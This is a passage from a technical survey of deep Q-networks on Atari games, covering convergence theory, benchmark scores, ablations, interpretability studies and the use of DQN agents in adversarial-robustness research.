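Gallici and colleagues' remedy is layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a layer so that their mean and spread are the same for every input. This limits g′ for any data. If g′ is at most 1, then 0.99g − g² can't exceed 0.245, and a small penalty on the size of the final layer's weights is enough to cancel the remainder. The curvature part shrinks as the layer gets wider. They proved that with normalisation, the penalty and a wide enough layer, the weights converge without a replay memory or a target network. In their test on Baird's counterexample, the combination stopped the divergence, mostly because of the normalisation.

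The 2015 DQN doesn't meet these assumptions. It has no layer normalisation or weight penalty, and its base learning rate is constant, whereas the proof requires one that shrinks towards zero. Its units set negative numbers to zero, so the network isn't smooth, as the proof requires. The proof also assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution and the next action from a given policy, but in DQN both change as the agent learns. Even where the theorem applies, the fixed point need not give the true action values.

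*Universal Approximation Theorem of Deep Q-Networks* (2025) contains a stronger result, convergence to the true action values, under added assumptions that ensure the correct weights are the only resting point and the averaged updates lead there from any start. In the two-state example, the correct weight, 0, is also a resting point, but off-policy updates push the weight away from it. The assumptions therefore exclude the behaviour that worries people about DQN, and nobody has shown that they hold for an Atari network.

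In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) worked out when an update is approximately a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest error in the action values. They used this result to build an algorithm that learned stably on simulated robot control tasks without target networks and scored near or above the best methods of the time. *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2024) still describes a significant gap between how well such algorithms work and how well theory explains them.

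### The scores on 49 games

The main evidence that DQN works is its scores, including its lead over earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. Mnih and colleagues tested each trained agent on 30 episodes of up to five minutes, with a random action 5% of the time. To compare scores across games, they used a normalised score:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

A normalised score of 0% matches random play and 100% matches the human tester. In Breakout, DQN averaged 401.2, random play 1.7 and the human 31.8, so DQN's normalised score is (401.2 − 1.7)/(31.8 − 1.7), or 1,327%.

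The human was a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, without sound, and could not pause, save or reload. The random player chose a new action ten times a second, about as fast as a person can press the fire button. When Mnih and colleagues let the random player choose 60 times a second, DQN's normalised score changed by more than 5% in only six games, and DQN scored far higher than the human in all six.

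DQN scored above 75% on 29 games, the level that Mnih and colleagues counted as broadly comparable with the tester. The tester was a good player with two hours of practice, not one of the best players in the world. The percentages also depend heavily on the human's score in each game. In Boxing the tester averaged only 4.3 points, so DQN's 71.8 is about 1,700%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses a human score of 30.5 for Breakout instead of 31.8, which would raise DQN's figure from 1,327% to 1,387%.

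Montezuma's Revenge is at the other end, with DQN doing no better than random play. The player has to climb ladders, cross gaps and avoid a skull before reaching a key, the first item that gives points. Random exploration almost never gets that far. Without a reward, every target is close to zero, so the agent has nothing to learn from. In Private Eye, a detective game with similarly distant rewards, DQN scored 1,788 against the human's 69,571, or 2.5% on the normalised scale. Mnih and colleagues wrote that games needing longer-term planning were a major challenge for every agent of the time.

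### Removing replay, the target network and the convolutions

To find out which parts mattered, Mnih and colleagues trained agents with and without replay memory and with and without a target network. They also trained an agent that kept both but replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer, which computes each action value as a weighted sum of the pixels. They tried three learning rates for each version and reported the best average score from periodic tests. The table gives the results as reproduced in Brunskill's *Lecture 6* (2022). Apart from one-point rounding differences, Parr gives the same figures for every agent except the linear one.

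| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both (DQN) | Both, with a linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 3 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 | 62 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 | 2,345 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 656 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 301 |

Replay made the larger difference in four of the five games. In Breakout, replay alone raised the score from 3 to 241, while the target network alone raised it only to 10. Seaquest is the exception, with 1,003 for the target network alone and 823 for replay alone. In every game, adding both parts raised the score by more than the sum of the separate gains, so the two parts aren't simply redundant. In River Raid, for example, the separate gains are 1,415 and 2,649 points, and the joint gain is 5,994.

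The linear agent scored far below DQN in all five games, including 3 against 317 in Breakout, when both used replay and a target network. Brunskill's lecture compares the same linear agent with a deep network that had neither, and notes that the deep network sometimes did worse. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a deep network, because the agents also differed in replay and the target network.

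A weighted sum of raw pixels is a weak baseline, however. Researchers later gave a linear learner fixed, generic features that shared some of a convolutional network's built-in assumptions, such as treating nearby objects as related wherever they are on the screen. This learner was competitive with DQN. The ablation therefore shows that the agent needs better features than raw pixels, but not that it has to learn them from reward.

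The agents in these experiments also trained for only 10 million frames, a fifth of the usual length, so a version that learned slowly may look worse than it would have after full training. Mnih and colleagues had also chosen their settings on a group of games that included three of the five tested here, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders, so the settings may suit the complete DQN better than the reduced versions. Neither limit is likely to explain gaps as large as the one in Breakout.

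### Testing the divergence theory in DQN

The ablations show that DQN's parts raise scores, but not that they do so by preventing divergence. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this directly by measuring how large the action values became in many variants of DQN. They varied the rule for computing targets, the number of steps before bootstrapping, the size of the network and the method of sampling transitions from the replay memory. They ran each of the 336 combinations three times on each of 57 games, for a total of more than 57,000 training runs. Each run lasted about 20 million emulator frames, a tenth of DQN's usual training.

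Reward clipping keeps true action values between −100 and 100, so van Hasselt and colleagues called any run with an estimate outside that range a soft divergence. Soft divergence was common, and estimates often exceeded a million, but they did not grow without bound in any run and typically fell back below 100. The two-state example behaved similarly once it had a second adjustable number. Mnih and colleagues' curves look much steadier, with average predicted values that stay below about 11 in Space Invaders and Seaquest throughout training.

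The choice of target rule had a large effect. When the main network both chose the next action and supplied its value, 61% of runs soft-diverged. When an older, frozen copy chose the action but the main network still supplied the value, the share fell to 33%. This version reduces overestimation without freezing the values in the target, so the drop suggests that overestimation causes part of the instability. The DQN and Double DQN rules, which both take their values from the frozen copy, were the most stable, with about 10% of runs soft-diverging under Double DQN's rule.

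Less bootstrapping also helped. A multi-step target adds up n rewards, rather than one, before adding an estimate, which it multiplies by γⁿ. Without a target network, 94% of one-step runs soft-diverged, compared with 21% of runs with n = 10.

Soft divergence became more common when van Hasselt and colleagues made the data more off-policy using prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large errors more often. From the weakest to the strongest prioritisation, soft divergence rose from 52% to 77% without a target network and from 2% to 23% with Double DQN's rule.

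Without a target network, the smallest networks soft-diverged in 53% of runs and larger ones in 67%, although the larger networks also played better. The researchers had expected larger networks to be more stable because they would act more like tables.

Runs with unrealistic value estimates tended to score badly, but some with estimates around 1,000 scored reasonably well, presumably because the actions were still ranked correctly. The best combination used ten-step targets, a large network, uniform replay and no target network. In these experiments, longer multi-step targets could therefore make up for the lack of a target network, at least over the first 20 million frames.

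### Double DQN, dueling networks, prioritised replay and Rainbow

Most of the early successors to DQN changed one part of it. Double DQN changed only the targets, which lowered the bias in the value estimates but didn't raise the score in every game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, the normalised score in Double Dunk, a basketball game, rose from 17% to 397%. Raw scores rose from 42 to 71 in Bowling, but fell from 401 to 375 in Breakout and from 1,629 to 931 in Asteroids.

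*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) compares Double DQN with variants that stay closer to the original idea of training two sets of estimates separately. In the game Alien, Double DQN averaged 2,805 points, while one variant averaged 4,315 and another 1,811.

Dueling networks changed the layers instead. Tan and Brunskill (2018) present them alongside DQN and Double DQN as the three popular value-based methods of the time. After the convolutions the network splits into two branches. One estimates V, how good the state is, and the other estimates A, how much better or worse each action is than the rest. The network then combines them:

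Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (the average of A over all actions)

When the Pong ball is on the far side of the screen, the choice of action hardly matters, but the state may still be good or bad. An ordinary DQN has to learn how good the state is through a separate output for each action. In a dueling network, all the actions share one estimate of the state's value, V, and an update for any action also adjusts V.

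Prioritised replay changed how the program draws transitions from its memory. The chance of drawing each one is proportional to the size of its last known error raised to a power α. With α = 1, a transition with an error of 1 comes up ten times as often as one with an error of 0.1. With α = 0.5 it comes up about three times as often, and with α = 0 the draw is uniform, as in DQN. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reports scores from games that began at positions taken from human play. One version of the method raised DQN's score in Alien from 570 to 1,191 but lowered it in Amidar from 133 to 99.

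*Rainbow* (2017) combined double Q-learning, dueling networks, prioritised replay and multi-step targets. It also estimated the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, and explored by adding learned noise to the weights. The combination set a new record on 57 Atari games, both for final scores and for how little play it needed to reach them.

The ablations in *Rainbow* removed one component at a time from the full agent. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step targets caused the largest drops in the median score, while removing double Q-learning or the dueling design made little difference. Those last two could still help a plain DQN, because an ablation only measures what a component adds to the rest of the agent. For instance, Rainbow confines its value estimates to a fixed range, which already limits the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant to reduce.

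### Whether replay and target networks are still needed

Gallici and colleagues built an agent, the parallelised Q-network (PQN), without a replay memory or a target network. PQN plays many copies of a game at once. After a few steps in each copy, it computes targets, trains on the new transitions and then discards them. The transitions in a batch come from separate games, so they are less alike than consecutive steps of one game. They also come from the current policy, so they are less off-policy than transitions drawn from a replay memory of the last million steps.

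PQN adds layer normalisation and replaces DQN's one-step target with a λ-return. Working backwards from the end of a short run, it computes

Rₜ = rₜ + γ [ λ Rₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ) maxₐ′ Q(sₜ₊₁, a′) ]

With λ = 0, this is the ordinary Q-learning target. Larger values give more weight to the rewards that followed and less to the network's estimates. In Gallici and colleagues' tests, λ = 0.65 did much better than λ = 0. Layer normalisation also raised scores significantly. PQN thus weakens all three ingredients of the deadly triad, which makes it hard to say how much of its stability comes from weakening any one of them.

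On a ten-game subset of Atari, PQN scored higher than Double DQN over the same number of frames, with about 780,000 weight updates instead of 12.5 million. It trained on all 57 games in about the time a standard DQN takes to train on one. It reached human level on 40 of them and did worst on games where exploration is hard. With 100 million extra frames, it matched Rainbow's median score. When Gallici and colleagues added a replay memory of a million transitions, the final score was the same, but training took about six times as long.

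Removing the memory without replacing it works much less well. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) tests a DQN that plays one game at a time and learns from each transition as it arrives. On 26 Atari games, its mean score after 40 million frames was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 is human level. Storing the last five transitions instead of one raised this to 0.30. Five successive moments of one game look nearly the same, so they lack the variety that PQN gets from playing many games at once.

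Target networks also have a drawback, because information about new rewards reaches the targets late. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Copying the weights a tenth as often lowered DQN's average performance over training by 23%, from 0.292 to 0.226. The paper proposes training mainly on transitions for which the old and new networks agree. With this change, the slower copying barely mattered, and scores were higher at both intervals (0.420 and 0.411).

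*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) studies a much stronger agent that replaces the target network with a rule limiting how far the value estimates can move. The most damaging ablation was to switch off this rule and take targets from a target network again. The paper suggests this is probably because the target network passes new information on too slowly. The rule helped even when the agent also had a target network. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) likewise notes that deep Q-learning's performance is sensitive to how often the program copies the weights to the target network.

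A Q-learning agent can therefore do without experience replay or a target network if something else varies its data and keeps its targets stable. The 2015 DQN has no such substitute, because it plays one game at a time, uses one-step targets and has no normalisation. In the 2015 ablations, removing replay or the target network greatly lowered its scores.

### DQN among current Atari agents

DQN's scores are now far below the best. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) lists final scores after 200 million frames with sticky actions. In Amidar, a maze game, DQN scored 1,269, Rainbow 2,390 and the human tester 1,720. BTR, a recent descendant of Rainbow, scored 7,201, and a version of BTR with memory scored 14,387. The human-normalised scores are 74% for DQN and 839% for BTR with memory.

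The gap is smaller but still clear across many games. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) compares agents on 56 games. Its DQN had a median score of 1.77 times the human level, while the paper's own method reached 4.09. PPO, which learns a policy directly and which Parr calls the most popular method as of autumn 2025, scored 1.73, about the same as DQN. R2D2, a more elaborate successor to DQN, scored 1.32, although its designers had reported much higher scores with far more training. Such rankings depend on how long each agent trains and under what rules.

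The human tester's score is no longer a demanding standard. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to beat it in all 57 games, including Montezuma's Revenge. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that LBC, an agent from 2023, averages more than 10,000% of the tester's score. When scores are measured against human world records instead, LBC averages 76.67% and Agent57 averages 76.26%.

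## What trained networks have learned: evidence from inspection

A high score does not show how a DQN picks its actions. An agent could win at Pong by following the ball, or by repeating a sequence of moves that happens to beat the computer. To learn how trained networks pick actions, researchers have recorded their outputs and hidden-layer activations and changed parts of the input. The results provide evidence for or against three separate claims: that the network predicts reward accurately in the states it visits, that its features track objects such as balls and enemies, and that it uses those objects for the reasons a person would.

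### Predicted values during play

Mnih and colleagues plotted the network's highest action value during part of a Breakout game. While the agent is clearing the lowest bricks, the value is about 17. It rises to about 21 when the ball is about to break through to the top of the wall, and passes 23 once the ball is through. The ball then bounces above the bricks and clears many of them without touching the paddle.

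The value rises to 21 before the extra bricks fall, so the network is predicting points, not just reacting to points already scored. The size of the values supports this. With γ = 0.99 and each brick counting as 1, an agent would have to break one brick every six steps forever to earn a value of 17. An agent working on the lowest bricks probably can't keep up that rate, because the ball has to return to the paddle after each one. Much of the 17 must therefore come from bricks further in the future, unless the estimate is too high.

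A similar plot for Pong shows a separate value for each action. When the ball is moving toward the agent's paddle, all the values are around 0.7. As the ball gets closer, the value of "up" stays high and the value of "down" falls to −0.9, because moving down would lose the point. After the agent returns the ball, the values rise until the ball reaches the left edge, where they all reflect the reward of 1 that the agent is about to receive.

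A point lost ten steps from now has a value of −0.99¹⁰, or about −0.90, if no rewards follow it. But play continues, and a strong agent wins most of the later points, so the true value of "down" is probably higher than −0.9. The network still ranks the two actions correctly.

The 2013 paper by Mnih and colleagues plots the network's predicted value during part of a game of Seaquest, in which the player commands a submarine. The value jumps when an enemy appears, peaks as the agent's torpedo is about to hit it, and then falls back to roughly where it started.

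These traces are good evidence that the network anticipates reward, but they cover a few chosen moments and don't measure accuracy. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a suitable measure, the value estimate error:

error(s) = v̂(s) − v(s)

Here v̂(s) is the network's estimate for a state, and v(s) is the average discounted return the agent goes on to collect from that state. Witty and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of states: those an agent reaches by following its own policy, those it could reach only by playing differently, and valid states that no sequence of moves in the training game could produce. A trace of ordinary play tests only the first kind. Even for those states, DQN's estimates tend to be too high because of the maximum in its targets.

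### Maps of the last hidden layer

To see which states the network treats as similar, Mnih and colleagues let an agent play Space Invaders for two hours of game time and recorded the 512 outputs of the last hidden layer for every state. They then used t-SNE to plot each state as a point in two dimensions. This method converts the distances between the 512-number lists into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the plotted points so that their neighbour probabilities match the originals as closely as possible.

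States that looked alike generally lay close together. Some screens that looked different but had similar predicted values did too. For instance, near the end of a level, screens with and without the orange bunkers that shelter the player lay close together, because the bunkers hardly matter by then. The network gave high values to screens full of enemies and to nearly empty ones, since clearing the last few enemies brings on a new full screen. Half-cleared screens got lower values because they offer less immediate reward.

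This pattern follows partly from the network's design. Each action value is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers plus a constant, so two states with nearly identical numbers must have nearly identical values, even in an untrained network. Different-looking screens can also produce similar numbers, which is more informative because it means the earlier layers have discarded some visible differences. The map preserves neighbours better than long distances, so the gap between two clusters or the size of a cluster may mean little.

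Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, made such maps of 120,000 states per game for DQNs trained on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They coloured the points by features they extracted from the screen, such as the position of the ball or the remaining oxygen, and followed the agent's path from cluster to cluster.

In Breakout, the agent's states fell in one group of clusters until it had carved a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and then in another group, whose clusters differed by the ball's position relative to the bricks. One cluster contained states in which an emulator bug let the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. The network valued these states as highly as those with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned something about the game's dynamics as well as its pixels.

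In Seaquest, the player earns a large bonus for bringing six divers to the surface. On the maps, states with a diver formed separate clusters, so the hidden layer did represent whether the agent had collected a diver. However, collecting one did not raise the predicted value, and the agent never collected more than two. Reward clipping and the long delay before the bonus both make the value of collecting divers hard to learn.

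The maps also exposed errors in the values. At the start of an episode there are no earlier frames, so the program fills the stack with blank ones. Zahavy and colleagues found that the network put these opening states in isolated clusters and gave them the wrong values. They suggested repeating the first frame instead.

They then automated the grouping of states, using each state's map coordinates, its predicted value and the states just before and after it. None of 10,000 models built from random clusters scored better than the one they chose. This is a weak test, since successive frames look alike and any sensible grouping would keep them together.

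### Whether the features track objects

In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2018) built a modified Q-network that is easier to inspect. For each action, the network learns a set of keys, which are lists of numbers, and each key has a fixed value between −25 and 25. The network compares the current state with the keys and averages their values, giving more weight to closer matches. A second network learns to turn hidden states back into images, so it can also produce an image for each key.

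In Ms. Pac-Man, the keys for moving right with a value of 25 produced pictures with yellow blobs in many places. Annasamy and Sycara suggest that the network had memorised positions of Pac-Man in which moving right had been rewarded, and they call its features "extremely shallow". But the pictures are an uncertain guide to the agent's choices, because the actions they indicated matched the agent's only 31% of the time for colour pictures and 20% for grey ones. Three actions made up nearly 65% of the agent's moves, so always guessing the most common one would have been right at least a fifth of the time.

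A more direct test is a linear probe. Researchers record a layer's outputs on many frames and fit a weighted sum of them to a known quantity, such as the height of the ball. They report R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than always guessing the average. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) applies probes to two learned simulators of Atari games. In Pong, linear probes recovered the ball's position with R² values of 0.97 and 0.98.

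A high R² alone doesn't show that training has produced a ball detector, because the image already contains the ball's position and untrained filters might preserve it. Norton (2026) notes in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* that some recent studies compare a pretrained encoder with one left at its random starting weights. Probing an untrained network in the same way would show how much of the fit is due to training.

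A high Pong score doesn't show that an agent's filters learned to find objects, because agents can play Pong well with random filters. Norton left the convolutional layers at their random starting weights and trained only the layers after them, and all five Pong agents finished with scores between +16 and +20. One that scored +18.8 had only three working units left in a layer of 64. On unaltered screens, these agents learned far more slowly than one with trained filters. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every input, they learned Pong about as fast as agents with trained filters did on unaltered screens, but a large gap remained in Breakout.

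A probe also can't show whether the agent uses the information the probe finds. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo and Pan (2026) could read the relative values of actions from the hidden layers of agents based on large language models, even when the model preferred a worse action. A DQN's choice can't conflict with its output values in this way, because it takes the action with the highest value. But its hidden layers can still contain an object's position when that position has little effect on any action value, as with the divers in Seaquest.

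### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, meaning how much the output would change with each pixel. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to read and instead blurred one small region at a time:

I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · A

I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen place and fades to 0 around it. I′ is the frame with A replacing I in proportion to M. The saliency of the chosen place is half the sum of the squared changes in the network's outputs when I′ replaces I. If the mask covers the Pong ball, the blur makes the ball's position uncertain, and a large change in the outputs means that they depend on that position.

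Greydanus and colleagues tested the saliency method on a case with a known answer. They added pixels at the top of the screen that indicated the move an expert agent would make, and trained networks to copy the expert. Control networks had random pixels in the same place. Both kinds of network played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps showed clearly which networks relied on the hints. When 31 students judged which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy, 11 picked the control agent from video alone and 18 did so after seeing the maps.

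These agents used A3C, which learns a policy and a state value as separate outputs, so each can have its own saliency map. Maps are harder to interpret for a DQN. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that each of a DQN's outputs mixes the value of the state with the value of the action. Blurring an object might lower every action value equally, which would make the object salient even though blurring it would not change the agent's choice.

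The larger problem is that researchers often use the maps to explain an agent's behaviour without testing the explanation. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim, which also appears in Zahavy and colleagues' paper, was that the Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no clear experiment could prove this wrong.

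They tested three other explanations by changing the game itself and using the game to render the new screen. Their agents used DQN's convolutional design but a different training method, A2C.

In Breakout, the saliency maps had highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the maps should highlight a tunnel elsewhere just as strongly. But the highlighting changed markedly when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored the whole scene. The agent may have learned about a gap in one part of the wall rather than tunnels in general. That would also fit the behavior of Zahavy and colleagues' DQN, which always dug on the left.

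In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Zahavy and colleagues had already concluded from gradient maps that DQN bases its estimates partly on the score digits. Atrey and colleagues tested the agent's dependence on the score by freezing it, counting it down, resetting it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward in every case, so the digits did affect its play. But the score's saliency stayed much the same whether the drop in reward was large or small, so it was a poor guide to how much the agent depended on the digits.

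The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies to avoid them, but moving enemies closer to the player had almost no effect on their saliency. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations and then testing those explanations with experiments.

### Whether the network uses objects as a person would

Researchers can also test a value network directly by changing the game. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent's value network estimates the value of states, not actions, and receives a list of objects instead of pixels. A diamond in Crafter is useful only to a player with an iron pickaxe, so they added and removed each item to create four versions of each state. The network gave the version with both items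 the highest value in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% for random rankings.

A network that gave a fixed bonus for each item would also pass this test. But the trained network generally gave lower values to states with more tools and materials. Swapping the inventories of early and late scenes changed the value in the expected direction in 89.1% of pairs. Each achievement gives a reward only once, so a full inventory is a sign that few rewards remain. The network therefore seems to have learned both a real rule about diamonds and a rough measure of how far the game has progressed.

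Nobody has shown as much for a DQN on Atari, and the evidence from Pong suggests that agents often rely on quirks of the game. Greydanus and colleagues' agent won over 95% of its games, often with a "kill shot" that the computer opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, its saliency map highlighted almost nothing but its own paddle, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that it was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that after a few million training steps, a standard DQN also perfects a kill shot, which it always aims at the upper or lower part of the screen.

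Another quirk is that the computer's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height shows roughly where the ball is. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes a Pong policy network that receives the positions of the paddles and the ball, and the ball's velocity, as numbers. After pruning, it averaged the maximum score of 21 with 37 parameters, few enough to reveal a brittle reliance on the opponent's position, which others had already found in Pong agents. A person would watch the ball, but training against only this opponent does little to favor that over watching the paddle. The two strategies give different results only when somebody changes how the opponent moves.

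## Why robustness researchers use DQN on Atari

Researchers who study attacks on trained agents often use DQN agents on Atari games. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the agents and environments of 52 studies in two tables. The counts below treat each row as one study. A row counts towards DQN if it names DQN, and towards Atari if it names Atari or one of its games.

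| | Studies | DQN | Atari | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 24 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Defences | 28 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

If Double DQN and Rainbow also count as DQN, the counts in the defence row rise to 12 for DQN and 6 for both. PPO is the next most common agent, with 16 rows across the two tables compared with 22 for DQN. DQN on Atari accounts for a quarter of all rows. That share is only a rough guide, because Wu and colleagues picked representative studies and included some on language models and image classifiers.

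Atari is much more common in studies of attacks that tamper with observations. Wu and colleagues discuss nine attack studies in that category, and seven of them use Atari, compared with only two of the other 15. The attacks in those 15 alter rewards, actions or the environment, or try to copy the agent's network, and many of the studies use grid worlds or simulated robots.

A second survey, by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, supports this picture in part. It traces the field to 2017, when Behzadan and Munir showed that adversarial examples work on DQNs and Huang and colleagues confirmed it, though other authors credit Huang's group with the discovery. But it lists Rainbow, PPO and two continuous-control algorithms as the most effective current methods, and DQN as one of the fundamental algorithms they developed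 from. Much of the survey also covers attacks on an environment's dynamics, such as friction or mass, and Atari games lack the adjustable settings these attacks need.

### Four games and a shared starting network

Researchers working on robust training have settled on four games: Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist and Road Runner. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road and scores a point for each crossing. In Bank Heist, the player drives through a maze, robbing banks and avoiding the police. In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that collects seed while fleeing a coyote. Freeway has three actions, Pong has six, and Bank Heist and Road Runner have 18 each.

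Li, Zhang and colleagues say in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) that they use these games "following recent works", and cite the three papers, from 2020, 2021 and 2022, that introduced SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN. All three methods train a DQN to withstand altered screens, as does CAR-DQN, which Li and colleagues propose. The same group used the four games again in a longer paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025).

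Research groups share trained networks as well as games. The developers of SA-DQN released ordinary DQNs trained for 6 million steps. Li and colleagues start every robust agent from these weights and train it for another 4.5 million steps. The perturbation budget rises from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million and then stays there. The two stages total 10.5 million steps, about a fifth of the training that the 2015 DQN received. For the 2025 comparison, Li and colleagues also used the official releases of the SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents.

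Starting every method from the same network makes comparisons fairer, because differences between the finished agents must come from the robust training. But each game's results then depend on that one network. If it happened to be unusually easy or hard to protect, every method would have the same advantage or disadvantage.

The agent these papers call "DQN" combines Double DQN with a dueling network, unlike the 2015 agent. Li and colleagues also give it one frame at a time instead of a stack of four. The input therefore has 7,056 values, and shifting all of them by 1/255 is a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.33, half that for a stack. A single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, but this agent still won all 50 of its test games 21–0.

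### What makes the combination convenient

Li and colleagues' stated reasons include following earlier work and the four games' high-dimensional pixel inputs and discrete actions. In the 2025 paper, they call DQN and PPO the baselines for value-based and policy-based learning, respectively, and note that value-based methods suit small action sets. The other advantages below are inferences from how the experiments work.

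Image input lets an attacker mislead the agent without hiding anything it needs. As Schott and colleagues note, altered pixels can deceive an agent while the picture looks nearly identical. When the input is instead a short list of positions and speeds, an alteration can remove critical information and make the task unsolvable. The agent's failure would be little evidence of a weakness, since a perfect player would fail too. In Pong, the ball is about 150 grey levels brighter than the background before the program shrinks the picture, so a shift of one level, or even five, can't hide it. Li and colleagues base their theory on a similar observation, that the best action for the true screen is usually also the best for the altered one.

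The finite action set makes it easy to tell whether an attack has changed a decision. It has done so only if a different action now has the highest value. A simulated robot's action is a list of forces, and almost any change to the input shifts those forces a little, so researchers have to decide how large a shift matters. Li and colleagues' tests reflect this difference. On Atari they use two attacks, both meant to make the agent's preferred action less likely. On robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo they use six, including random noise, an attack that maximises the change in the agent's action probabilities, and two that train a second agent as the attacker.

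Counting changed actions can still exaggerate the damage from an attack. The fire button doesn't move the paddle in Pong, so the six actions produce only three movements. If an attack switches the agent from "up" to "up with fire", the action counts as changed even though the paddle moves the same way.

A DQN also gives the attacker a simple target, because in tests it normally takes the action with the highest value. If the top two values are 0.70 and 0.68, the attacker can change the action by lowering the first value relative to the second by slightly more than 0.02. Against an agent that chooses actions randomly according to their probabilities, the same attack might only make a bad move more likely, and measuring the effect would take more games.

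However, the easiest decisions to change are often the least important. If the values 0.70 and 0.68 are accurate, choosing the second action lowers the agent's expected discounted reward by only 0.02. Wu and colleagues make the related point that many existing attacks push the agent towards a worse action at each step without necessarily reducing its total reward by much.

The game score helps here because it adds up the consequences of all the changed decisions. An agent that misses one ball in Pong may recover or may lose the next point as well, whereas a classifier that mislabels one picture has made only one error. Pong's score also has clear limits, though the lower limit of −21 hides some differences. Random play averaged about −20.7 in Mnih and colleagues' tests, so researchers can't tell from a score of −21 whether an attacker merely confused the agent or controlled its every move.

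DQN's small size probably also attracts researchers who want proofs of robustness. To prove that no allowed alteration to the input can change an action, they compute the range of values each unit could take, layer by layer. These ranges tend to widen with each layer, so a network with few layers is easier to analyze. Results from such a network may not carry over to a larger one. Schott and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found larger models can be less robust.

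### What the experiments cost

Robust training on Atari takes about a day or less on one graphics card. Li and colleagues timed the 4.5 million steps on a GeForce RTX 3090, a consumer card from 2020:

| Method | Hours |
|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN | 12 |
| CAR-DQN | 14 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20 |
| SA-DQN | 27 |

These times exclude the first 6 million steps, which the released network makes unnecessary. Training all four methods once on one game takes 73 hours, so four games take about 12 days on a single card. Five runs of each method on those four games would take about two months. The 57 commonly used Atari games would take nearly six months even with one run of each method, which probably helps explain why the set of games has stayed so small.

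Attacks need much less computation. Schott and colleagues estimate that the simplest gradient attack takes one forward and one backward pass for each altered observation. Versions that repeat this step take tens to hundreds of passes, and attacks without access to the weights take hundreds or thousands of queries. A backward pass requires roughly twice as many multiplications as a forward pass, so a ten-step attack on the 2015 network requires under 300 million multiplications per decision. A modern graphics card can do that in a small fraction of a second.

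The best-documented reason for using the same agent and games is precedent. Researchers need published results to compare a new method with, and each new paper adds to the results available for these four games. Low computing needs don't explain the preference for Atari over robot simulators. Li and colleagues trained each robust PPO agent without a graphics card in about two hours on three of the MuJoCo tasks and nine hours on the fourth.

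### Rules that decide whether scores are comparable

Scores on the same Atari games may not be comparable, because they depend on how each game starts and ends, how much randomness the emulator adds, and how the program processes each image before the agent receives it.

Starting each game with a random number of idle frames adds little variety. The emulator and an agent that always takes its highest-valued action are both deterministic, so up to 30 idle frames allow at most about 30 different games. If all 30 starts are equally likely, 50 test games will include only about 24 or 25 different ones on average, so the standard error will make the result look more certain than it is.

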